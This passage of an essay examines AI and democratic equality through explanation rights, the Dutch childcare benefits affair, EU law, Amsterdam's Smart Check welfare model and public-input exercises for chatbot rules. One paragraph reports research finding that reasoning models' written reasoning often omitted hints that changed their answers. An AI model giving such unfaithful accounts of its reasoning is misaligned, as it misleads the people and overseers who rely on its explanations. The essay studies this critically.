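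Persuasion is also a normal part of democracy, and a chatbot doesn't seem to wrong someone by giving her good evidence that a conspiracy theory is false. The weak version of the argument is consistent with this, since it applies to deception and pressure rather than influence. But the debaters remain a puzzle, because they too persuaded people more when they made more claims, and hardly anyone thinks that a debater violates other people's equal standing by talking fast.

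One difference is that the company behind a popular chatbot can decide which positions it will argue for in millions of conversations at once. Another follows from Anderson's idea that equals take it for granted that they will consult each other. A voter might refute every argument a campaign's chatbot makes, but its instructions will stay the same and it will use the same arguments on her neighbour. A human canvasser may be stubborn, but he can have second thoughts or tell the campaign that people on Mill Road have a good objection. A campaign could come closer to consulting voters by having someone read the objections its chatbot receives, though it would have little incentive to act on them.

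### Convenience and the charge of paternalism

Many people don't want to reflect more than they already do. A nun may have promised to obey her superior, and a tired father may want a chatbot to tell him which school to choose without listing considerations. Requiring technology to support reflection seems to impose a philosopher's idea of a good life on both.

Anderson's distinction between access and actual functioning is a good reply, because she guarantees only access. On her account, people have effective access to something when they can achieve it with means they already have, even if that takes some effort. So the nun and the father must have the means to think a question through, but nobody has to make them do it. A chatbot could give the father a short answer and let him click a button to see the reasons.

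A user's consent doesn't excuse everything. Anderson would void slave contracts because they breach what people owe each other, and the same reason applies to deception. So a company that deceives its users can't defend itself by saying that they enjoyed the product, and forbidding the deception doesn't insult their ability to run their own lives. This almost completely answers the charge of paternalism against the weak version of the argument.

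Anderson's distinction between access and functioning works less well for the strong version of the argument, because reflection is partly a skill and, unlike access to a library, can be lost through disuse. A person who lets a chatbot form her opinions for ten years may no longer know how to start forming her own. If keeping the ability requires practice, then guaranteeing access over a whole life may require some actual functioning, which the distinction was supposed to avoid. Nobody has yet studied people for long enough to know how serious this problem is. Until someone does, making adults practise would be hard to justify.

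Default settings cause a different difficulty. When Gauthier and colleagues began their study, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. All of them could have switched to the chronological feed with a tap, so in an obvious sense they had access to it. But some had probably never thought about switching, and few could have known that the default would show them less than half as much news as the chronological feed. A designer has to choose some default, and letting people decide doesn't settle which one. Anderson's idea of effective access at least implies that users should know what the setting does. It doesn't imply that the chronological feed should be the default, and people who prefer the algorithmic feed have a reasonable claim too.

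The distinction also barely accounts for effects on other people. If the father stops thinking about politics, he may be happy to accept his own loss. But he still votes, and if enough people do the same, those who do think about politics will also live under poorly examined laws. Democracies have usually accepted this risk from adults and tried to reduce it through schools. Pupils have to write essays even when they don't want to, and few people call that an insult to their autonomy. A school could reasonably choose a chatbot that asks for a pupil's first attempt before offering any help, but adults should be able to turn that feature off.

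## Explanation owed to the people affected

People can't reflect on a decision about their lives if nobody tells them the reasons for it. A claimant whose benefit stops without explanation can't judge whether the office treated her fairly or work out what to do next. Anderson regards two people as equals only when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions "by principles acceptable to the other". An official who cuts someone's income and won't say why has not accepted that obligation.

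The obligation still applies when software does the calculation, because people chose the software and decided to act on its output. They owe the person affected a reason she can understand, dispute and act on. A page of numerical weights doesn't justify a decision to someone who can't interpret it. A principle can hardly count as acceptable to her if she had no chance to object, so she needs to see the facts the office used and be able to report errors to somebody. Because Anderson guarantees people knowledge of their own situation and options, the reason should also help her see what she could do differently. She doesn't have to agree with it. For example, a man who is refused a loan he can't afford may resent the refusal even though he was given a reason he could not reasonably reject.

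### The model, the decision and the policy

Suppose a lender's formula starts every applicant at 40 points, adds 10 for each full year in their current job (up to 30 points), and subtracts 15 for each missed payment on record. The lender approves anyone with at least 50. Amina has been in her job for one year and has one missed payment, so she scores 35 and the lender refuses her.

The lender could explain how the model works by publishing the formula. It could explain its decision about Amina by telling her that the missed payment lowered her score by 15 points, and that without it she would have scored exactly 50. Or it could justify the policy by saying why time in a job should count and why the cut-off is 50.

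If the missed payment belongs to another person with the same name, Amina needs the lender to explain its decision about her. If she changed jobs to live near a dying parent, her file contains no mistake, and her complaint is that the lender counts years in a job. Even a clear explanation of the formula doesn't address that complaint.

Most real systems are harder to explain than this one. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies keep some systems secret, other systems have too many parts for any one person to understand, and some models rely on patterns among so many variables that even experts can't follow them. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but does little about the other two sources.

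### Vredenburgh on planning and self-advocacy

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers. Some teachers lost their jobs and could find nobody to explain their scores. Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to argue that people have a right to explanations because they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy". By this she means being able to represent one's interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules, and get mistakes corrected. These abilities depend on each other, since it makes little sense to spend two years qualifying for a post if a clerical error could disqualify you without your ever finding out.

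The right to an explanation applies to hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, including private ones that control important goods. Naudts gives the example of delivery drivers, who work under automated management systems that they can't see into or control. Vredenburgh doesn't think anyone owes an explanation when little is at stake, so a company wouldn't have to explain why its music app chose the next song.

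She wants institutions to give people a high-level description of the relevant rule, along with supporting information suited to their purpose. Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs the reasons that are supposed to justify the rule. Someone who is planning needs to know what generally causes the outcome the institution cares about, such as what makes people more likely to repay a loan. Neither needs to see the computer code or know an official's private motives.

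Knowing a system's general rule can be enough for people to correct its mistakes. Australia's Robodebt system, designed to find people who had been overpaid benefits, estimated their income in each fortnight by spreading their yearly income evenly. Suppose a fruit picker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The system would estimate her income at A$1,000 in every fortnight, and might send her a debt notice for benefits she was entitled to. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own file.

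Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations as well as evidence of unfair treatment, even if an audit might provide that evidence more cheaply. Her example is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom several employers rejected after personality tests. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Without such help, most applicants wouldn't know what a red score was supposed to measure or whether it was a good reason to reject them.

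Explanations can also be too difficult for people to use, so Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates, as some welfare offices once did with caseworkers. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing. An adviser would probably help a poor claimant more than any advance in explaining models. But advisers cost more than Vredenburgh's argument sometimes suggests, since half an hour with each of 10,000 claimants adds up to 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

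*No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation. Vredenburgh, who defends the right, concedes that an explanation of a refused benefit is useless without an appeals process, and that a society with many routes to a good job has less need to explain each rejection. The right is therefore one part of a larger set of protections, but it is still needed, because a claimant can't easily use an appeal if she has no idea what went wrong.

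### Lazar on power and the public

Lazar is more concerned with what the powerful owe to the public as a whole. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. Software can concentrate this power. For example, the head of the company behind COMPAS could tell engineers to prefer one measure of fairness to another, and so affect bail decisions in dozens of places where nobody had elected him.

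In Lazar's view, even when such power produces good results, it is permissible only if the people who hold it stay within proper limits and have authorisation from those they hold it over. Both conditions help to restore equality, because they give the public some control over the people who control them. But the public can exercise this control only if they can find out whether the powerful have met the conditions. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.

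Lazar illustrates this with a town that uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter wardens in secret and keeps no record of their names. If one of them orders you to pick up a can, you can't tell her from any other stranger giving orders. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority, even though its residents meant to.

The publicity requirement covers much more than a model's formula. Officials should be able to show which rules a system applies, what data its designers used, and who authorised each step. They should also be able to show whether a trivial change in someone's data would have reversed the result. Lazar doesn't expect officials to explain every decision to everyone, but a reasonably competent citizen must be able to check the system. Representatives can do some of the checking.

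Lazar goes further and claims that people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals. That seems too strong. If a secret system judged Amina by exactly the rules she would have chosen, she would have less to complain about than someone it treated unfairly. But she would still depend on the goodwill of people she couldn't check, and Anderson's theory recognises that complaint.

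Lazar argues that customers' agreement to a private company's terms is a weak defense if they had no reasonable alternative. He also points out that governments often leave companies to enforce the law, for example by making platforms remove pirated films. Platforms can face penalties for removing too little, so they predictably remove too much and in effect rewrite copyright law without permission. The argument is weaker for a company that governs nobody, and Lazar accepts that the full procedural standards may not apply to it.

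The duties Vredenburgh and Lazar describe are both necessary. Amina wouldn't learn from a report to parliament on a lender's formula that somebody else's missed payment is in her file. And a lender could send 10,000 accurate refusal letters without anyone noticing that most went to the same few neighbourhoods.

### Human secrecy, gaming and accuracy

Human officials are opaque too. A caseworker may not know why she distrusted a claimant, and may invent a respectable reason afterwards. Lazar replies that an institution can still show which procedure she followed, what evidence she had, and whether she treated similar cases alike. Vredenburgh adds that American discrimination law doesn't depend on knowing what a decision-maker was thinking. Regulators look for suspicious patterns, such as an employer hiring one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group, and the employer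 must then justify its method. In the earlier hiring example, a model selected 50% of one group and 20% of another. The second rate is 40% of the first, so the employer would have to justify using the model. The opacity of human officials therefore doesn't excuse opaque software, and is a reason to demand better explanations from officials as well.

Explanations can also help people game a score. If Amina stays in her job for two more years just to reach 55 points, she may be no better at repaying loans. Vredenburgh proposes telling people what makes repayment more likely, so that they improve their finances and not just their scores. This only partly works, because the lender will still use the score, and Amina could follow the advice, become a safer borrower and be refused again.

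Lazar suggests giving sensitive details to the public's representatives instead of to the people the system judges. That is a good solution for fraud detection. A benefits office could show its selection criteria to a parliamentary committee but not to applicants, and still tell each parent which receipt is missing.

The objection from accuracy is harder to answer. Suppose that among 1,000 poor applicants who would repay a loan, a simple formula approves 600 and an opaque model approves 700. Banning the opaque model would deny loans to a hundred of these people, and somebody would have to justify that to them. Lazar discusses a similar case in medicine, where most patients would choose a mysterious treatment that works over a well-understood one that works less well. He points out that doctors can test treatments in randomised trials, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their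 doctors. A borrower has less reason to trust a lender. The lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't easily prove that its refusals were correct.

Vredenburgh would allow more abstract explanations when an institution distributes benefits, provided that everyone is equally well placed to understand what it is looking for. When it imposes serious harms or withholds entitlements, she would forbid procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply. This division is sensible, though a loan can be a benefit to one person and a necessity to another. The conflict between accuracy and explanation is also often smaller than it looks. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

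### Explanations that don't match the decision

An explanation may also be false. Engineers often explain a complicated model by building a simpler one that gives similar results. Suppose a lender's model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, and the simpler model agrees with it in 95% of cases. The two models disagree about 50 people, all of whom could be among those refused. Half of the refused applicants would then receive an explanation based on a rule that would have approved them. Vredenburgh acknowledges that simplified models can create an illusion of understanding and make it easier for unfair decision-makers to hide.

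Language models make the problem worse because they can write a plausible reason for almost anything. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. These models are old now, but the result is a good reason not to accept a model's own account of why it rejected a job applicant.

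A company can test such an explanation by changing the factor it mentions and running the system again. If Amina's missed payment was decisive, removing it will turn the refusal into an approval. If the system still refuses her, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, and she should not have to plan her finances around it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated large numbers of parents as fraudsters or made them repay ruinous sums of childcare benefit. From 2013, it used a risk classification model to help choose which applications officials should check. The model learned from earlier applications and gave each new one a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no information about why an application had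 scored highly, so they couldn't have told a parent the reason.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Applicants had no practical way to find out about the indicator for themselves.

Some families were drawn into the affair by routes other than the model. In 2014, officials stopped the benefits of families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven because they suspected the agency of fraud. The national ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families in 2017 and found it disproportionately harsh. Parents often sent in documents without learning what was still missing. When some finally obtained their files in 2019, officials had blacked out many pages.

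The amounts were so large because the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. This rule applied however officials had selected a family. A mother who had received €12,000 and could not account for €400 might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019.

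A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Estimates at the time put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the authorities have since recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. Both totals include parents who were affected by means other than the model, so they don't measure the harm that the model did by itself.

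A letter naming the missing receipt might have saved many families, in line with Vredenburgh's argument. Showing the model's indicators to an outside body could have exposed the use of nationality years earlier, which supports Lazar's argument. But neither would have helped the mother with the €400 gap. She needed someone to justify the rule to her, and it is hard to imagine a justification she could have accepted.

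Dutch law required officials to give reasons for their decisions throughout this period. A legal duty to explain is of little use when officials can satisfy it with a standard phrase and the courts defer to them.

### What European law provides

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. Organisations may make them only when they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the result. She can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to explanation.

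Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In the first, from December 2023, a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, a person could have been refused a loan after receiving a score that the bank didn't understand and the agency didn't have to explain.

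In February 2025, the court ruled on a complaint by an Austrian customer. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the agency might tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as in the example of Amina's missed payment. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests.

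The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds a right to an explanation for people who suffer serious adverse effects from a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system. These include systems used in employment, credit, public benefits and policing. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, Stanciu (2025) calls this the only right that the act gives to affected people. The right covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help, so it reaches further than the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions.

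Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but a court may have to decide whether anyone can use it before December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amending law published in July postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the systems that Article 86 covers, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU text attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities. The amendment did not change the date of Article 86, so people have a right against users of high-risk systems before the rules defining those systems apply.

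As amended, the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this could exempt a bank's existing credit model from Article 86 for as long as the bank does not significantly change its design. The GDPR would still apply to it. Other parts of the EU's package of digital reforms are still under negotiation, and agreement is expected in the first half of 2027, according to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

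| Law | How the model works | Why it led to this decision | Why the policy is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the two rulings | In general terms | Yes, if the decision counts as automated | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Only the system's role | Yes, the main elements | No |

People must look elsewhere for a justification of the policy. In 2020, for example, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because the law behind it made the system too hard to check. But campaigners had to sue to get that ruling.

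Suppose a model like the Dutch one selected a parent today and an official then reclaimed her benefit. If the official had genuinely reviewed her file, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions might not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act was written for such cases, but the office might not have to comply until 2030 if its model was old enough. Even if she had both rights, the office would have to explain only why it thought she owed money, not why a gap of €400 should cost her €12,000.

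## Participation in the design and governance of AI

The Dutch mother who had to repay €12,000 over a gap of €400 would have gained more from a say in the rule than from an explanation of it. People who want affected groups to have a say over AI usually argue that it improves results. For example, a claimant can tell designers that fruit pickers earn nothing in winter, which helps them build a system that makes fewer mistakes. But if auditors could find the same mistakes more cheaply, the office would have no reason, on this argument, to consult claimants.

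In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) look for a reason to democratize AI that doesn't depend on results. They define democratizing AI as giving affected people influence over how organisations design, use and govern it, beyond the influence they already have through elections and laws. Both of their arguments concern how the people who run a system relate to the people it affects.

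### The value of being heard

The first argument starts with studies of courtrooms and other settings, going back to the 1970s, which have found that people are more satisfied with a decision when they think the process was fair, even if they lose. They care about "voice", the chance to be heard, and about "benevolence", which means that decision-makers are willing to consider their needs and make this clear. Meyerson and Mackenzie, whose work on procedural justice Wielinga and Buijsman use, suggest that a judge who listens shows a person that the community values her, which supports her self-respect.

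In 2019, Lee and colleagues studied an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining its rules did not make people think the process was fairer. People rated the process as significantly fairer when their group could try out other divisions, discuss them and depart from the algorithm's recommendation, although 80% of the groups kept the algorithm's division.

Wielinga and Buijsman think voice and benevolence explain the improvement, but they accept that people may instead have discovered that the algorithm's division was hard to improve on. An experiment could test this by showing some groups every alternative without letting them choose one. If those groups thought the process was as fair as the groups that could choose did, information would explain the result better than having a say.

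People can also feel fairly treated when they aren't. A company could exploit these findings by adding a "request a review" button that does nothing. The evidence therefore shows what people care about better than it shows what they are owed. The requirement of benevolence helps, because a company that adds a fake button isn't willing to consider its customers' needs. But that requirement is a moral claim, which satisfaction surveys can't establish.

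### Young on domination and oppression

The second argument comes from *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In her account, people live under domination when others can determine the conditions of their actions "without reciprocation", that is, without giving them the same power in return. Wielinga and Buijsman apply this to search engines and social media, which many people can hardly avoid, and to government software that selects people for checks. They cite research on Dutch municipalities, where civil servants often develop such software without a policy decision by elected politicians. The people it selects then have no say in how it works. Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that these systems dominate people unless those people gain some control over them.

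Taken literally, the definition covers too much. An engineer who retimes traffic lights also changes the conditions under which thousands of drivers act, and few would call this domination. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that Young doesn't say how much influence is enough to count as domination. The argument works best for systems that are hard to avoid and that control something people need to stand as equals, such as an income.

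Wielinga and Buijsman think that if an elected government orders a system, the system no longer dominates the citizens who took part in that decision. But it can still oppress them. Young defines oppression as an institutional constraint on people's ability to develop their skills and express their experience where others will listen. She identifies five forms: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. Cultural imperialism occurs when a dominant group's experience is treated as everyone's, so that other groups become invisible or appear only as stereotypes. A majority vote may do little about this, since most voters may share the stereotype.

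Young's theory therefore requires that affected people have representatives, especially if they belong to oppressed groups, and that decision-makers give due weight to what those representatives say. The studies of voice and benevolence support much the same conclusion. Wielinga and Buijsman add that inclusion matters even when it doesn't improve the outcome.

### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

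The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes these calls in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). One of his objections is that AI has no pervasive effect of its own, because it always works inside an institution that already has power. If a welfare office treats people badly, the office needs reform, whether it uses software or not. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social media networks and search engines could not exist without their algorithms. Himmelreich seems right about the welfare office, but his point only changes what people should have a say in. They could ask for a say in how the office makes decisions, including which software it uses.

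Himmelreich also argues that new forms of participation are redundant, because elected bodies already govern AI. The EU AI Act, for instance, came from institutions that answer to voters. Wielinga and Buijsman respond that laws leave many important choices open. If a law allows generative AI only if it puts watermarks on its output, for example, voters have not decided that companies may replace their translators with it.

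This reply is right about the translators, but it does not by itself justify a new body, because no law settles every choice and a parliament may have good reasons to leave staffing to employers and unions. Supporters of a new body need to show that a choice seriously affects people's standing and that existing institutions give those people no effective influence over it.

The objection about cost is more troubling for egalitarians because the most marginalised people tend to lack the time and money to take part, as with the council hearing on the bus route. Workshops on a city's welfare software could therefore produce a design that reflects the views of better-off residents but appears to have public approval, entrenching the inequality they were meant to reduce. Wielinga and Buijsman propose paying participants and making special arrangements to represent oppressed groups. Both measures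 help but make participation more expensive.

Himmelreich thinks democratization is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to call for it. A majority can vote for a discriminatory hiring tool. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that a process that gives real weight to oppressed groups would probably reduce such injustices, and that people have a claim to be heard anyway. The first answer is plausible, but it is a prediction and needs evidence. Himmelreich would rather make existing public administration more democratic than create more opportunities for direct participation.

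### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam is a good test of these arguments because the city consulted welfare recipients about an algorithm and then went ahead against their advice. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker screens the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the person's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

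The safeguards were unusually thorough. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its designers chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to particular characteristics. The city commissioned assessments of the risks to privacy and human rights, and published a description of the model. It promised in *Researchworthiness*, its Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, that one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate it and a third would make the final decision. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved.

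Amsterdam's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare and could raise subjects of its own. Officials first presented Smart Check, an algorithm for detecting irregularities in welfare applications, to the council in late 2021, about two years after design began. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists the council's three objections: treating characteristics such as age as signs of fraud was discriminatory, processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, and the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control. The council estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

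The designers removed age and other variables in response but continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it. He may have been right. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI, and they still fundamentally rejected it. But if people reject a system however carefully officials build it, that is a reason to ask whether they object to its purpose rather than its design.

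The first tests, in May 2022, went badly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses figures that the city calculated for the journalists. The city's main fairness test compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch applicants. Among the people it flagged, the model was wrong about 33.3% of those without Dutch nationality and 39.6% of the Dutch. The model therefore looked biased against foreigners on the first measure and against Dutch people on the second. Officials chose the first measure because they wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but the people who bear the burden might have had views on it.

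The designers then changed how much weight the model gave to past cases from different nationalities, and most of this gap disappeared. In the 2023 live pilot, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction.

| Stage | Whom it wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers before Smart Check | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men and people without Dutch nationality |
| Model after reweighting, in tests | Men; the gap by nationality mostly disappeared |
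| Same model in the live pilot | Women (22% more often than men) and Dutch nationals |

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, so chance may account for some of these differences. Accounts of the model's performance also conflict. The journalists found that it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and to flag fewer people wrongly, though the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. It also suggests that the cut-off was too low, which would have been easy to correct, but the change in bias was harder to explain.

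In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs on the city's executive, stopped the Smart Check project. He said later that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm turned out to be heavily biased. The elected city council agreed in April 2024. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Himmelreich could point out that elected politicians, not a special body for participation, stopped the system. But they almost missed their chance to discuss it, because city councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide. Elected bodies can control a system only if officials tell them about it while they can still refuse it.

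The Participation Council could change the design but could not stop the project. According to openresearch.amsterdam, participation played "a crucial role" in the project's development, and the politicians' concerns reflected those of the Participation Council. This is accurate but incomplete, because the city ran the pilot a year after the Participation Council had asked it to stop, and ended the project only when it could not rule out discrimination. A veto might have given the Participation Council too much power, since 15 people would have decided for the whole city. As a compromise, Amsterdam could have required its elected council to vote publicly on any system that the Participation Council rejected.

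Ending Smart Check also returned applicants to caseworkers whose decisions the city had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory. Members had wanted the city to deal with other problems, such as the rising cost of living and the constant demands for paperwork. They could comment on the software, but only after the city had decided to focus on it.

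The municipality formally abolished the council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The executive had proposed this about two weeks after it stopped Smart Check. The timing looks awkward, but nothing in the decision connects the two.

A successor council has existed since early 2025 under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). It can also give unsolicited advice, and the executive must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time. But the executive appoints the members and the chair, and nobody from the old council may join. The explanatory notes present this last rule as a way to give other people a turn, but it also excludes everyone who learned from Smart Check how to question an algorithm. In October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) opened membership to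 former recipients and outside experts, while aiming to reserve at least six of a maximum of twelve seats for current recipients or their organisations.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried to involve the public in writing rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that the models use to judge possible replies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers replaced Anthropic's list with one from the public.

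The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but the recruitment company's tools could not match them by race. They also excluded people who had not heard of generative AI, because earlier trials with such people had produced poor data. This made the exercise easier to run, but it left out people who might one day encounter a chatbot at a benefits office without having chosen to use one.

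Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records the invitation to participants, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They voted on short statements on a website called Polis and could add their own after voting on 30. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements, basing seven on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals that a constitution could not carry out, including one that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

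To choose among the rest, they used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second group that does. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. One that 86% of each group agreed with would score 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, and pass. One that 99% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group agreed with would score 0.59 and fail, even though about 85% of all participants agreed with it.

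*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process more democratic than the usual kind but still a form of majority rule. That isn't quite right, because a large minority can block something most people want, as the second statement shows. Smaller minorities have much less protection. If 5% of each group are blind and they all oppose a statement that everyone else likes, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90, and passes easily. The two groups also come from voting patterns, so they need not match any of the social groups Young wanted to protect.

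The 0.723 threshold had no democratic basis either. Huang and colleagues chose it so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. This made the two easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail. They discuss this and other choices that could have affected the result.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and the needs of disabled people, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well in language and mathematics. On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories.

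The models also answered some questions differently. When someone asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other refused to answer. The public's model more often declined to give political opinions, though, and its answers matched the views of every American political group slightly less well.

The experiment therefore showed that public input can change how a model behaves without making it less capable, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed the public's wishes. Participants also voted on each principle separately, so they could support both honesty and kindness without being asked what the model should do when a kind answer would be misleading.

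Anthropic used the public constitution to train a research model rather than the Claude that people were using. It announced that it had added a principle about disability rights from the project to Claude's constitution when it released Claude 3 in March 2024. Participants had influence, but the company decided how much of their work to use.

### OpenAI's survey and the later use of public input

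OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same replies according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over politics, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

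OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or practicality. The company acknowledges that it was less likely to change its higher-level rules, and that it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It also worries that a process with so many automated steps may not be legitimate enough.

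Participants saw prompts that OpenAI had selected and did not comment on the Model Spec as a whole. A participant with strong views about whether a chatbot should ever pose as a friend to lonely teenagers could express them only if one of her prompts raised the subject. The 80% figure is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because it measures agreement only on the questions OpenAI chose to ask.

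| Process | Who chose the questions | Whether participants could add their own | What their input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | City officials | Yes, through unsolicited advice | Some of the model's variables |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Yes, by writing statements | All the principles of one research model |
| OpenAI's survey | OpenAI | Only through comments and scoring criteria for set prompts | Some of the Model Spec |

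None of these groups could stop a system, and only the welfare recipients tried. In Collective Constitutional AI, people could write more or less what they liked, but most of what they wrote affected only an experiment. OpenAI gave people less freedom, but their input could affect a widely used product. A better process would let people raise the issues they choose and let their input affect systems in wide use.

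Claims about public input have become more ambitious than the practice. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was investing in mechanisms such as collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. A thousand people who rank sample answers can give a company useful advice, but ranking answers doesn't give them control over the company.

### Unpaid work and participation as publicity

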